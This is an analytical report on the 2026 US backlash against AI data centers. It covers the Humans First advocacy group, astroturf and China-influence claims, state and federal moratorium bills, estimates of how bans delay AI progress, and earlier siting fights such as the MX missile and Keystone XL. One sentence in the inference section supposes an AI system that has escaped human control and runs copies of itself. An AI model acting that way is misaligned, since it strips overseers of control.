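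The sign-ups may be more valuable than the protests. Humans First now has contacts in 42 states, and Kremer planned to start training grassroots organizers. It could ask every local organizer who took part in July to endorse the May letter. If even a quarter of them agreed, their endorsements would be much better evidence of a movement for AI safety than the number of protests.

### The bus tour

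In September the group took a "Data Center Revolt" bus through midterm states, arguing that residents were subsidizing wealthy corporations without having a voice (Parks 2026, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*). The bus stopped in Lincoln, Illinois (Raju 2026, *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*), and on September 30 in Box Elder County, Utah, the site of the giant Stratos project. There, Kylie Kremer of Humans First posed with a cardboard cutout of Kevin O'Leary, the television personality behind the project. According to KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*, the message was that public involvement in data center planning and AI expansion was important.

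The principle of "public involvement" could also cover AI models, and it suits conservative audiences who resent distant elites. But residents can have a vote on a data center without the government testing the AI models trained there. The group's own analysis after the midterms measured how host counties had voted, but not whether their residents had come to support rules on models.

Humans First has recruited conservatives who want frontier models to require government approval. It has also worked with people who want to stop a data center, but it has not shown that these opponents came to support the approval requirement.

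### The astroturf charge

Some of the group's conservative critics call it astroturf. Jordan Schachtel, whose essay Sacks had shared in March, argues this in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. Zhang and Agarwal worked for CAIS when they incorporated the group, a connection they did not advertise. CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, whose main backer is the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Schachtel also found that the group's early Instagram posts showed mostly staff of allied organizations instead of the everyday people it claimed to represent. Berrien adds in *Fake MAGA?* that the group organized protests through Action Network, a platform built for progressive causes.

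Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and had already separated from CAIS when she joined. She also said Moskovitz had not donated to CAIS for several years. She told Transformer that she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier, and that she is "not for sale". Allen denied that anyone had recruited him as a stooge.

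The critics are largely right about how Humans First began. CAIS staff founded it and began the search that led to Kremer, and CAIS lent it money. Her answer about Moskovitz could be true, but CAIS could still have used his foundation's earlier grants to make the loan. By August the group had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not disclose its size. Publishing the amount and a list of later donors would answer most of the remaining questions.

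The group did not hide its origins very carefully, though, since its organizers told reporters about CAIS in March. Many of its critics also have an interest in discrediting it. Sacks is a technology investor who opposes federal regulation of AI. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of the industry-backed Leading the Future, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. The incorporation papers are real, but the critics' interests help explain why so small a group attracted so much attention.

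The charge of manufacturing a crowd fails for the local protests. The Kenilworth residents had their own grievances and organization, and there is no record that Humans First paid for the advertisements Spaziani saw. One Republican consultant claimed that a photograph of protesters was AI-generated, apparently wrongly. The protesters did not know of Humans First, which is embarrassing for a group trying to build a coalition but is also its best defense against the charge. If CAIS had paid for the protests to promote its own agenda, the signs would presumably have mentioned AI safety.

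### The claim that China pays for the opposition

A more sweeping accusation is that China is behind the backlash. In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum attributed some of the opposition to "foreign-sourced dark money". O'Leary claimed that two "cells" in Utah, the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the consulting firm Elevate Strategies, were working against his project for the Chinese government. Both denied it. According to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, reporters who checked the nonprofit's tax documents found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade, which is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's talk of millions of dollars.

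Industry groups have cited foreign social media posts, including some from "Indiana Life," a Facebook page run from Bangladesh with 44,000 followers. The other accounts they cited were in South Asia, Africa and Poland. But the groups admit they can't quantify how many posts come from China or its proxies, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. A page like "Indiana Life" may just be using a popular subject to attract an audience, and some of the posts repeated American news stories.

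At least one probable Chinese operation has posted against data centers. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write the posts while posing as Americans. It concluded that a private Chinese firm working for provincial governments was probably responsible, that the posts had little effect, and that the debate already existed. The last conclusion is especially credible because OpenAI would benefit commercially from blaming the opposition on foreigners. Darren Linvill, whose center at Clemson University tracks foreign influence campaigns, told WNYC that his team hadn't found much. He could not rule out secret payments from China, but he thought China had no need to make them because real people already felt so strongly.

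The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which later promoted the data center dividend, also published a report alleging Chinese influence, but the report offered little direct evidence of a coordinated campaign. Even if there were a real campaign of posts about power bills, it would not be evidence about who attended a hearing in Cass County. The accusation of astroturfing is partly true, which makes it more serious for AI safety advocates than the accusation of Chinese influence.

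### DeSantis's two bills in Florida

Governor Ron DeSantis asked Florida's legislature to limit data centers and, separately, to pass an "AI Bill of Rights". The table shows the votes reported by The Capitolist in *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026), by WUSF (2026), and by Costeines in *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (2026). The Florida Senate (2026) records what happened to the first AI bill.

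| Bill | Subject | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 484 | Data centers | Senate 31–6, House 92–16 | DeSantis signed it on May 7, 2026 |
| SB 482 | AI Bill of Rights | Senate 35–2 | Died on March 13 without a House vote |
| SB 2-D | AI Bill of Rights, refiled | Senate 37–1 | House refused to consider it in April |

The data center law addresses several of the residents' complaints. It required utilities to propose tariffs by October 1 that make each very large customer pay its full cost of service, including new lines and power plants. It also reinforces local governments' power to refuse a data center. The law is much weaker on secrecy, because it lets cities and counties sign NDAs that hide a proposal for up to 12 months (Turner, *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*, 2026). Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026)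 reported that the House had rewritten the bill after talks with the White House. DeSantis called the result both "watered down" and "a pretty strong first step".

The AI Bill of Rights was mainly about consumers and children. It would have required a parent's consent before a minor could hold an account with a companion chatbot, according to the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence and Data Centers* (2026). It would also have required operators to give chatbot users periodic notifications and restricted government contracts for AI. The bill would have regulated how companies offer AI products, but it would not have made anyone test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. DeSantis worries about what maturing AI could do to humanity, but neither of his bills dealt directly with that danger.

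The Senate votes suggest that legislators will act on AI as well as data centers, since 95% of the senators voting supported the first AI bill and 84% supported the data center bill. The AI bill failed because House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican who often fights with DeSantis, would not allow a vote. Perez maintained that the federal government should handle the issue. In April he also objected that nobody had filed a bill before the special session began (Mitchell, 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*).

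DeSantis kept the subjects in separate bills, which made it easy for the House to pass one and ignore the other. With a single bill, representatives would have had to accept the AI rules, remove them in public, or reject protection from higher electricity costs, and they might well have removed the rules.

Humans First campaigned for the AI bill, and Kremer led a group to Perez's office to demand a vote. This came closer than the July protests did to getting grassroots conservatives to support a specific AI law. But the group came as supporters of Humans First, and there is no report that Floridians fighting a data center joined them or made the AI bill part of their own campaign.

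### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez addressed both data centers and AI safety in one bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Sanders introduced it on March 25, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. The bill would immediately stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country. The Senate text covers any data center that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any above 20 MW that has very power-dense server racks or liquid cooling.

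Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that met three sets of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them from their jobs.
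- New data centers do not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and affected communities can approve or reject them.

All three sets of conditions have to be met before the moratorium ends. If Congress protected ratepayers and gave every county a veto but did nothing about AI products, the moratorium would continue. A resident who backs the bill because of her electricity costs is also backing a requirement for government approval of AI products, whether or not she cares about it. The sponsors also included a ban on exporting computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws, to keep companies from avoiding the rules by moving abroad.

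The link is weaker than it looks, because the bill does not specify which agency would approve products or what tests they would have to pass. Congress could meet the condition with a very lenient approval law, or repeal the moratorium at any time. The AI condition would last only as long as enough voters insisted on it, so it depends partly on whether local opponents want it.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists them. AP had judged the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Neither version has become law, and both expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors could reintroduce them under the new Democratic majorities,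 but Trump could veto them.

The first condition closely resembles what Kremer, Bannon and the other signers requested in May. Kremer and Sanders both want the government to approve powerful AI before its release, but they disagree about a national moratorium on data centers, even though data centers might seem like the issue that would unite left and right. The Kenilworth protesters, who chanted that data centers have "got to go", were arguably closer to Sanders on construction than to the group whose national day they had joined.

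Unlike the bill, local restrictions have not made construction depend on federal rules for AI. Cass County paused permits until August 2027 to write zoning rules, and many Ohio towns capped data centers at 25 MW. These restrictions are limited evidence of what residents want, because a county has no authority over AI models and a court might strike down a zoning rule that tried to regulate them. A county board could, however, pass a resolution urging Congress to require safety tests. If a Republican county with a pending data center did so at its residents' request, that would be clearer evidence of support for AI safety than any of the rallies.

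## Would blocking data centers slow the development of advanced AI?

A county could slow AI development by limiting the computing power available to AI companies, even though it has no authority over their models. Refusing a permit has this effect only if the developer can't build the same capacity elsewhere in time. Even then, the AI company can protect the training of its next model by using computers that would otherwise serve its users, and better methods may make up part of the loss. One county's refusal is therefore unlikely to matter, but a halt across most of the country could delay the companies by months.

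### The estimate of 5 to 10 hours

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has estimated that a one-year ban in one state probably delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who reports the figure, says it assumes developers build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Building any of them elsewhere would shorten the delay. Masley does not give Narayanan's other assumptions, such as how much the state would have built or how strongly progress depends on computing.

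A simple model helps to show what the estimate implies. Suppose the computing available to AI companies grows by a factor of G each year, and a ban removes a share f of the total. The companies keep 1 − f of what they would have had, and growth brings them back to the original level after a delay of

ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(G) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If computing triples every year (G = 3) and the ban removes 1% (f = 0.01), the delay is 0.01005 / 1.0986, or 0.00915 years, which is about 80 hours. The table gives the delay for other shares. The growth rate and the shares are illustrative assumptions.

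| Share of all computing removed | Delay if computing triples every year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 hours |
| 1% | 80 hours |
| 10% | 5 weeks |
| 25% | 3 months |
| 50% | 7.6 months |
| 67% | 1 year |

A delay of 5 to 10 hours corresponds to a loss of only 0.06 to 0.13% of all computing, which is very little for a whole state. If computing triples in a year, two-thirds of the year-end total is new. An average state would host 2% of the new capacity, so a ban there would remove about 1.3% of the total and cause a delay of about 107 hours, assuming for simplicity that all computing is in the United States.

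Narayanan may have been thinking of a state that builds less than average. New York would fit, because it had almost no data centers when it became the first state to pause them (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*).

Or Narayanan may think that progress depends less on computing than the formula assumes. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss his idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, have to test them on real roads and learn from the failures, which takes time even with more computers.

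Better algorithms also shorten the delay caused by a shortage of computers. If algorithms improved as fast as computing grows, the two together would multiply a company's effective computing by nine each year instead of three, and losing 1% of its computers would delay it by 40 hours instead of 80. But researchers need computers to test new algorithms, so a shortage would slow that work too, and the delay would be between 40 and 80 hours.

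A year-long data center ban in an average state delays AI by between 5 and 107 hours, less than a week even at the high end.

### Rebuilding somewhere else

Even the estimate of a week assumes that developers don't rebuild the blocked projects elsewhere, which they often can. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, and uses it to argue that local moratoria need federal support. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* argues that the control such bans offer is largely an illusion, and also predicts that "if one state doesn’t build data centers, another will." The two organizations want opposite policies, so their agreement that projects will move is fairly persuasive.

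A ban delays AI development much less if developers build the blocked data centers elsewhere. If a ban would have removed 1% of computing but developers rebuild 80% of that elsewhere on schedule, the loss is 0.2% and the delay falls from 80 hours to 16. If the replacement data centers open late, developers are short of that computing only until the centers open.

Masley's impression is that the large AI companies mostly go elsewhere rather than fight local opposition. Saline Township, where the developer sued, is an exception. A photograph in The Week's *Data centers* (2026) shows that the $16 billion campus there for Oracle and OpenAI was under construction by October. A company that has found an unusually good site may prefer suing to looking for another one.

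Any slowdown would also be delayed. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a data center costing around $3 billion takes one to two years to build, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. According to Brookings, moratoria generally don't slow projects already under way. If a county refuses a permit in December 2026, the refusal will therefore mostly affect the computing available in 2028 or later, and can't delay a dangerous model trained before then.

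Blocking a data center reduces a company's computing only if sites with enough electricity are scarcer than chips and the chips have to wait. If chips are scarcer, the company installs them in another building. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, takes chips to be the better target. Krueger thinks that voters want a pause on AI itself and that governments could stop its development, but only by controlling chips.

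### Training or inference?

The argument that local opposition does little for AI safety also depends on which data centers it stops. Most dangerous capabilities first appear in frontier training, which takes place at perhaps a dozen campuses. As of about September 2026, Masley knew of no such campus that opponents had blocked.

This still appears to be true in early December, although opponents have challenged some very large projects. Neither the Port Washington vote nor the Project Jupiter lawsuit has stopped the campus involved. Project Hazelnut comes closest to an exception because a court order has halted construction, but Amazon could use that complex for training, inference or ordinary cloud services.

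Masley's count also covers the campuses where companies train models now, while county hearings in 2026 are about sites that would open in 2028. The Google project that Tenaska may be planning in Nebraska would need enough power for large-scale training, and it faces moratoria in three counties. If Google gives up on Nebraska, opponents may have stopped a future training campus without anyone knowing.

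A company that loses a site can choose which activities to cut. Suppose it planned to use 40 units of computing for training and 60 for inference, but loses 10 units because a project is blocked. It can keep training at 40 and cut inference to 50. Users then pay more or wait longer for answers, but the company can still release its next model on time. Masley considers this bad for safety, because the models keep improving while the public has less chance to see what they can do.

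The company can't do this indefinitely, because revenue from inference pays for training. Training also increasingly includes inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make the behavior that led to good results more likely. Producing those attempts takes the same computation as answering a user's question, so a site built for inference can also help to train a model.

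Limiting inference can also reduce some of the dangers that concern AI safety advocates. A criminal who wants thousands of copies of a model to search for security flaws needs computers to run them on, and so would an AI system that had escaped human control. With less computing available, fewer copies could run at once. But a general shortage raises the price for harmless uses as well as dangerous ones, and a well-funded attacker can pay more than a school.

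### When opposition could matter more

A blocked site is harder to replace when electricity is scarce than the estimates so far assume. Big Technology, a technology newsletter, reported concern that as many as half of the data centers due to open in 2026 could be late, with shortages of power and equipment a key cause. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that developers who secured power and equipment contracts early have been bringing capacity online quickly. If a county rejects a project that already has a power connection, the developer may have to join the back of a utility's queue elsewhere. A rejection sets the developer back much less if the project was still years from getting power.

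The largest estimate of the opposition's effect comes from the investment research firm Bernstein. According to the website Live in the Future, Bernstein found that local and state opposition had "stranded" $380 billion worth of planned data centers with 38 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, 2.5 times the capacity of all those operating in the United States.

This comparison puts operating data centers at about 15 GW, but data centers used 4.7% of the roughly 4,100 terawatt-hours of electricity the US consumed in 2024. That is an average of about 22 GW, more than their supposed total capacity. Developers also wouldn't have built all 38 GW soon. The research firm Sightline counted nearly 6 GW coming online in 2025, a record, and at that pace 38 GW would take more than six years. Much of the stranded capacity probably wouldn't have opened for years, if ever.

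A delay that affects every new site harms a company more than losing one site. Suppose a company builds a campus ten times as powerful as its last one every two years, and waits for each to open before starting the next. After five years, its computing power has grown about 316-fold. If local disputes add six months to every campus, it grows only 100-fold in five years and takes another fifteen months to reach 316-fold. Real companies plan several campuses at once and can drop the one facing the strongest local opposition, so they would lose less than this.

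Investors may also demand a higher return if they think a local government could stop a project. A 12-month pause "can feel like a financial eternity" for a developer, according to Commercial Observer's *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*. A Newsday column from August described the move toward blanket delays and bans as a new level of risk for technology companies, utilities and equipment suppliers. One extra percentage point of interest on a $10 billion loan would cost the developer another $100 million a year. A rich company could afford that, but a smaller developer with a lot of debt might not be able to.

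Local opponents could get too much credit for a slowdown that has other causes. When AI stocks fell sharply in November, President Trump blamed the Democrats' election victory. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, point out that the stocks had already fallen sharply before the election, as investors realized that revenue was unlikely to match spending. In October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If companies can't pay for all the data centers they have planned, they will cancel some anyway, and a county that blocks one of those does not slow AI progress.

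Companies can get around local bans by building elsewhere only while enough places will accept their projects. *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argued in August that a few state bans would not have affected AI, because companies could build in Texas instead of New York. But by then Texas was pausing data centers too.

On August 3, Texas Governor Abbott halted data center approvals, with no clear end date, until state agencies had audited the data centers seeking to connect to the grid (ABC13 Houston, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*, 2026). About 300 large projects could face delays, but many others were exempt (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit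 approval for data centers*, 2026). The new governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio have promised their own moratoria.

The effect of such bans would grow faster than the number of states that adopt them. In a simple example, ten states each plan the same amount of construction and could each accept a quarter more than planned. If two of them ban data centers, the other eight can take all of the displaced projects. If five ban them, the other five can take only a quarter of the displaced projects, and 37.5% of the planned construction is lost. If that construction would have supplied two-thirds of all computing at the end of the year, total computing would be 25% lower, which corresponds to a delay of about three months in the table above.

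So far the country is closer to the two-state case. Aton reported in August that most states have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction, but a developer can often avoid a local pause by building in the next county. Statewide bans in Texas, Georgia and Ohio would remove many of those alternative sites, particularly if the bans applied to projects that already had power.

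### A national moratorium

A national moratorium would close every site in the country at once. If it stopped all growth in computing power for a year, AI companies would end the year with a third of the computing power they had expected, and the delay would be a full year.

In practice the delay would probably be shorter. If the law let companies put newer chips into existing buildings, and this raised computing power by 30%, the same model gives a delay of about nine months. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would prevent this by banning upgrades as well as new construction. Companies could still look for better algorithms. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they would spend their money on research with the computers they have and on power plants for later. It concludes that a year's freeze might delay frontier AI by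 only months.

Progress could also speed up suddenly when the moratorium ended. A commenter on the LessWrong post warns of an overhang, a stock of unused potential that companies could exploit all at once. If companies kept buying chips during the freeze and installed them soon after it ended, progress would quickly return to its earlier trend, perhaps producing more dangerous systems than they knew how to handle. The commenter thinks a pause is worthwhile only if people use the time for safety work.

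A moratorium might not last a full year either, because Congress would come under pressure to end it if many people lost their jobs. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, has warned that halting data centers could threaten US economic growth, according to Compute Forecast's *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns AI Data Center Halt Risks Recession* (2026). BlackRock invests heavily in infrastructure and would lose from a halt, but Noahpinion, which favors limits on AI's use of resources in the long run, also expects serious damage to the economy.

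### Moving abroad

American companies could also respond to a national moratorium by building in other countries. Without export controls like those in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, they could send the chips they had bought for Ohio or Texas overseas. Foreign competitors would keep building either way. Masley thinks a national moratorium might be good policy if combined with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up. He says this is the main way his skepticism about the backlash could prove wrong.

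Relocation abroad would be harder than moving to the next county. Korolov (2026) reported in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that numerous jurisdictions around the world already have moratoria, and Tech Brew's *The data center alarm heard ’round the world* describes similar complaints about power, water and pollution in many countries. War is another risk. A data center was among the first targets in the war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *States shouldn’t reap AI benefits without bearing costs*, an opinion article in favor of hosting most of this infrastructure in the United States. These obstacles would slow relocation, but a government that wanted the investment could offer land and power quickly.

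For AI safety, moving a training campus abroad could be worse than keeping it in the United States. Masley points out that regulators are lucky that frontier training currently needs a few enormous sites, which are hard to hide. If political pressure scattered the work among smaller buildings or foreign countries, governments would find it harder to know who was training what. American law could still apply to an American company's model, but inspectors would need another government's permission to visit a foreign site.

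## Did local opponents in earlier siting fights join wider movements?

Only a few local opponents joined wider movements, and some of them later left once their own problem was solved. Before data centers, Americans fought over missile bases, gas terminals, pipelines and wind farms, and in several of those disputes a national movement tried to recruit nearby residents.

### How a local dispute spreads

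Sociologists use the term "scale shift" for the change from separate local disputes to coordinated action on a wider demand. Tarrow and McAdam (2005), in *Transnational Protest and Global Activism*, use a definition they first published with Charles Tilly in 2001: coordinated protests increase in number and level, and involve a wider range of people whose claims and identities become linked. If commissioners in one county only copy the text of a neighboring county's moratorium, the protest has spread between counties but has not shifted scale. *The Dimensions of Diffusion* uses the term only for cases where people at different sites coordinate, or create a joint body to press their claims in a larger political arena.

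Tarrow and McAdam concentrate on two ways local protests spread. In relational diffusion, news of a protest travels between people who already know each other. Black ministers in Baton Rouge organized a bus boycott in 1953, and the tactic reached Montgomery two years later through a network of ministers. In brokerage, somebody connects groups that had no contact before, as civil rights organizers did when they recruited white students from northern campuses to work in Mississippi in the summer of 1964. Either way, people have to decide that they resemble the other group enough to act with it.

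Tarrow and McAdam hypothesize that diffusion is more common than brokerage because it takes less time and effort, but that it rarely spreads a protest beyond the kind of people who started it. They expect brokerage to reach further, but to create weaker ties and be more likely to change the original movement. They illustrate these hypotheses with three movements, which is enough to suggest what to look for but not to establish general laws.

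In their account, the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s shows a risk of brokerage. The campaign, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding nuclear weapons, spread through local and state referendums. Its organizers put their headquarters in St. Louis to keep some distance from the established arms control groups. As the campaign grew, political groups with their own agendas in Congress and elections became more involved, a more moderate program became dominant, and many grassroots members left or became inactive.

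A broker also needs an argument that connects the two causes. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues (1986) called one way of connecting them "frame bridging". A frame is an interpretation of what is wrong and who is to blame. Bridging links one group's complaint to another group's cause when the two are compatible but the groups have had no connection. They started from the premise that people join a movement only if their own interpretation comes to fit the movement's in some way, and they drew on fieldwork on two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighborhood groups.

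They distinguished bridging from frame extension, in which a movement adds potential recruits' concerns to its own program. A climate group that starts talking about property rights has extended its frame, but the ranchers it hopes to attract may not have changed their views.

### Twenty communities, one movement

Most research on social movements looks at movements that grew large enough to notice. McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, considers this a serious error because it makes movements look like the normal response to a threat. To avoid it, he and Hilary Boudet started with communities that had a reason to protest, whether or not anyone did. They chose 20 places where companies had proposed large energy projects risky enough to require a formal federal environmental review. More than half of the projects were terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG),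 which is natural gas chilled into a liquid so that ships can carry it.

Only one of the 20 communities produced what McAdam counts as an opposition movement, and it was short-lived and tame. There were 28 protests in total, with no arrests, injuries or property damage. In nearly a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs.

One case in 20 is a small number to generalize from, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. The count of protests also leaves out people who wrote letters or spoke at hearings, which can be enough to sway a planning commission. But the study helps correct for the attention that dramatic local fights receive. Only some of the people with a reason to object organize locally, and only some of those go on to join a national cause.

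Even active protesters mostly focus on local issues. McAdam and Boudet (2012), in *From Not in My Backyard to Not in Anyone's Backyard*, cite an earlier study of protest events in Chicago between 1970 and 2000. Only 6% of the events had a national focus, and nearly three-quarters concerned the city or a neighborhood.

In her dissertation, *Contentious politics in liquefied natural gas facility siting* (2010), Boudet compared 13 LNG proposals to learn which communities mobilize. Communities with plenty of resources mobilized whether or not the threat was severe, while poorer ones depended more on a serious threat and a political opening. Wherever residents mobilized, the project failed, but projects also failed where nobody fought them. Companies had proposed more than 50 terminals since 2000, and only five were operating when she wrote. Protest can't explain most of that gap, because cheap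 American shale gas was removing the reason to import gas.

### Where gas opponents formed regional movements

*From NIMBY to NIABY* (Boudet 2011) examines when people move from "not in my backyard" to "not in anyone's backyard". Opponents of liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminals formed regional movements on the Gulf and West Coasts but not in the Northeast, although people fought individual terminals in all three regions. Boudet attributes the difference to frame bridging, relational diffusion, brokerage and certification (endorsement by someone whose authority outsiders respect). Two features of the Northeast also seem to have hindered coordination there.

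On the Gulf Coast, several developers planned "open-loop" LNG terminals, which would warm the liquefied gas with huge volumes of seawater and kill fish eggs and larvae. Commercial fishermen, anglers and environmentalists all objected to this design, at terminals many miles apart, and federal fisheries officials shared their concern. In 2006 Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, vetoed an open-loop terminal, and the developer later won approval for a closed-loop design. The movement had spread across the region without opposing LNG itself, and a change of equipment was enough to satisfy it.

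A West Coast coalition called Ratepayers for Affordable Clean Energy went further, opposing gas import terminals and arguing for renewable power instead. Developers could not have met that demand by changing a terminal's cooling or heating system.

In the Northeast, by contrast, groups fighting the Weaver's Cove terminal in Massachusetts formed a coalition to oppose LNG terminals anywhere in Narragansett Bay, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Public resistance narrowing LNG options in North America*. The coalition's opposition extended beyond a single site but was still limited to one bay.

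Siting disputes may lead opponents to care about energy policy, as the West Coast cases suggest, but people already active in a wider movement can also take up a siting dispute. *Scaling up site disputes* examines protests in Whitehorse, in Canada's Yukon, over a plan to replace diesel backup generators with gas ones. Activists who already opposed hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, linked the generators to distant gas wells and presented the whole territory as "local" to the city's residents. The dispute gave their movement a larger audience. To know whether it also won converts, researchers would have to ask residents what they had thought about fracking before the plan appeared.

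### The MX missile

In 1979 the Air Force announced a plan to hide 200 MX nuclear missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada, so the Soviet Union would not know which shelters to attack. The installations would have spread across an area about the size of New Jersey and needed 9,000 miles of roads, according to Time's *Mormon leaders protest*. The project offered rural counties an economic boom. Bradley's *The MX Missile Project* describes how residents of Beaver County, Utah, weighed that against an influx of 12,000 to 105,000 construction workers.

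According to the American Historical Association, opposition to the missile began with Native American treaty-rights movements and the Sagebrush Rebellion, a loose collection of ranchers who favored states' rights. The two groups disagreed about who owned the desert, but both wanted to protect the land and avoid living in what one newspaper called a "bullseye for attack". National disarmament groups went further and wanted the government not to build the missile at all.

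The bullseye argument connected these aims because it treated the missile's purpose as a local harm. Opponents also needed credible people to make the argument. Joe Griggs, a Nevada opponent, told The Christian Science Monitor that opposition would not have developed without defense experts who could show that the plan made the country less secure (*Diverse group closes ranks to oppose MX deployment*). By then, ranchers, environmentalists, snowmobilers and backpackers were working together.

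The most important messenger was the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, to which two-thirds of Utah's people belonged. A Mormon attorney had quietly lobbied its leaders, his son recalls in Ploughshares' *My Dad Moved the Mormon Church on Nukes*. On May 5, 1981, the leaders issued the *First Presidency Statement on Basing of MX Missile*, which warned against the "terrifying arms race" before turning to the two states. It also objected that the plan would bring in so many outsiders. Utah's Republican senators, Orrin Hatch and Jake Garn, immediately switched from promoting the plan to fighting it, according to the history blog Today in Mormon History's *35 years ago today* (2016). The same post quotes a New York Times editorial that dismissed the church's appeal to national morality as a cover for an "obviously parochial interest".

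The editorial was too harsh on the church, whose statement condemned the arms race in general, but it was right about the senators, who were trying to keep the missile out of Utah. That October, President Reagan dropped the desert plan but kept the missile, according to EBSCO's reference article on the dispute. The Air Force eventually put 50 of the missiles in existing silos in Wyoming. The ranchers had won everything they asked for. The disarmament movement still had missiles to oppose, though fewer than the Air Force first planned, and it had fewer allies.

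Some people did change their minds. One opponent told the public broadcaster WGBH that people first objected to the basing plan and later also objected to the missile itself on ethical grounds. This is an activist's memory of fellow activists, so it is better evidence that such changes happened than that they were typical.

The alliance did not last. High Country News later looked up former members and found that they had tolerated a good deal to stay together, including one man's racist talk, which allies had kept quiet about. Wayne Hage, a Nevada rancher who had vocally opposed the missile, went on to sue the Forest Service over grazing rights and to declare that "there are no public lands". Environmentalists who had sided with him against the Air Force now opposed him over public lands.

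Local harm can still influence Nevada's politicians on nuclear weapons. Inkstick's *Forced to Listen, Government Hears from Locals in Nuclear Weapons Towns* reports that a recent campaign led the state legislature to vote unanimously against any return to explosive nuclear testing near Las Vegas. But the vote, like the MX fight, concerned desert land in Nevada.

### Keystone XL

The alliance against the Keystone XL pipeline lasted longer. In 2008 TransCanada proposed a pipeline to carry crude oil from Alberta's tar sands to Nebraska, where it would connect to other lines running to the Gulf Coast. The original route crossed the Sandhills, grass-covered dunes above the Ogallala Aquifer, which supplies ranchers with most of their water. Ranchers feared a leak, and many were angrier that a foreign company could use eminent domain to take a strip of their land. Tribes objected to the risk to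 water and to construction across land that treaties had promised them. Climate campaigners wanted the oil to stay in the ground, and more than 1,200 people let police arrest them at a 2011 protest outside the White House.

In August 2011, Nebraska's Republican governor, Dave Heineman, asked President Obama to reject the pipeline's original route, but stressed that he did not oppose pipelines. TransCanada agreed that November to avoid the Sandhills, and Heineman approved the new route in January 2013. The governor, and probably many Nebraskans who shared his view, had objected to the pipeline's location.

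Landowners on the new route still faced eminent domain, and they kept fighting. Their main link to other opponents was Jane Kleeb, a Democratic organizer who had founded Bold Nebraska in 2010. In conservative areas she emphasized property rights and water first, and climate second. In 2013 volunteers built a barn with solar panels and a wind turbine on the route. The next year ranchers and tribal members, calling themselves the Cowboy Indian Alliance, rode horses to the National Mall in Washington. In 2018 Art and Helen Tanderup, who farmed on the route, deeded a piece of their land to the Ponca people, whose ancestors the government had forced to march across it.

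President Obama refused the Keystone XL pipeline a permit in 2015, President Trump revived the project in 2017, and President Biden canceled it in 2021. By then most landowners along the route had signed agreements with the company, so even this well-known alliance relied on a minority of about 90 holdouts.

Some of the ties survived Keystone's cancellation because the same opponents took on another project. Summit Carbon Solutions planned a pipeline network to carry carbon dioxide from Midwestern ethanol plants to underground storage in North Dakota. Bold's organizers and a lawyer who had represented Keystone landowners helped farmers resist it. In 2025, heavily Republican South Dakota banned the use of eminent domain for carbon dioxide pipelines.

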